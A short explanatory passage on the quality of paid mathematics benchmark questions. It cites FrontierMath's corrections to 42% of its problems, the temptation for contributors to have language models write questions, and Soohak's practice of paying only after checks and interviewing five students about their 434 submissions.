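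High pay doesn't guarantee sound questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced corrections to errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. High pay also doesn't remove the temptation to use a language model, because saving an hour's work is worth more to someone who earns $300 for the result than to someone who earns 40 cents. For *Soohak (2026)*, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, the organisers paid contributors only after a question had passed their checks. Five students had submitted 434 questions between them, and the organisers invited the students to their office to confirm that a language model had not written the questions.
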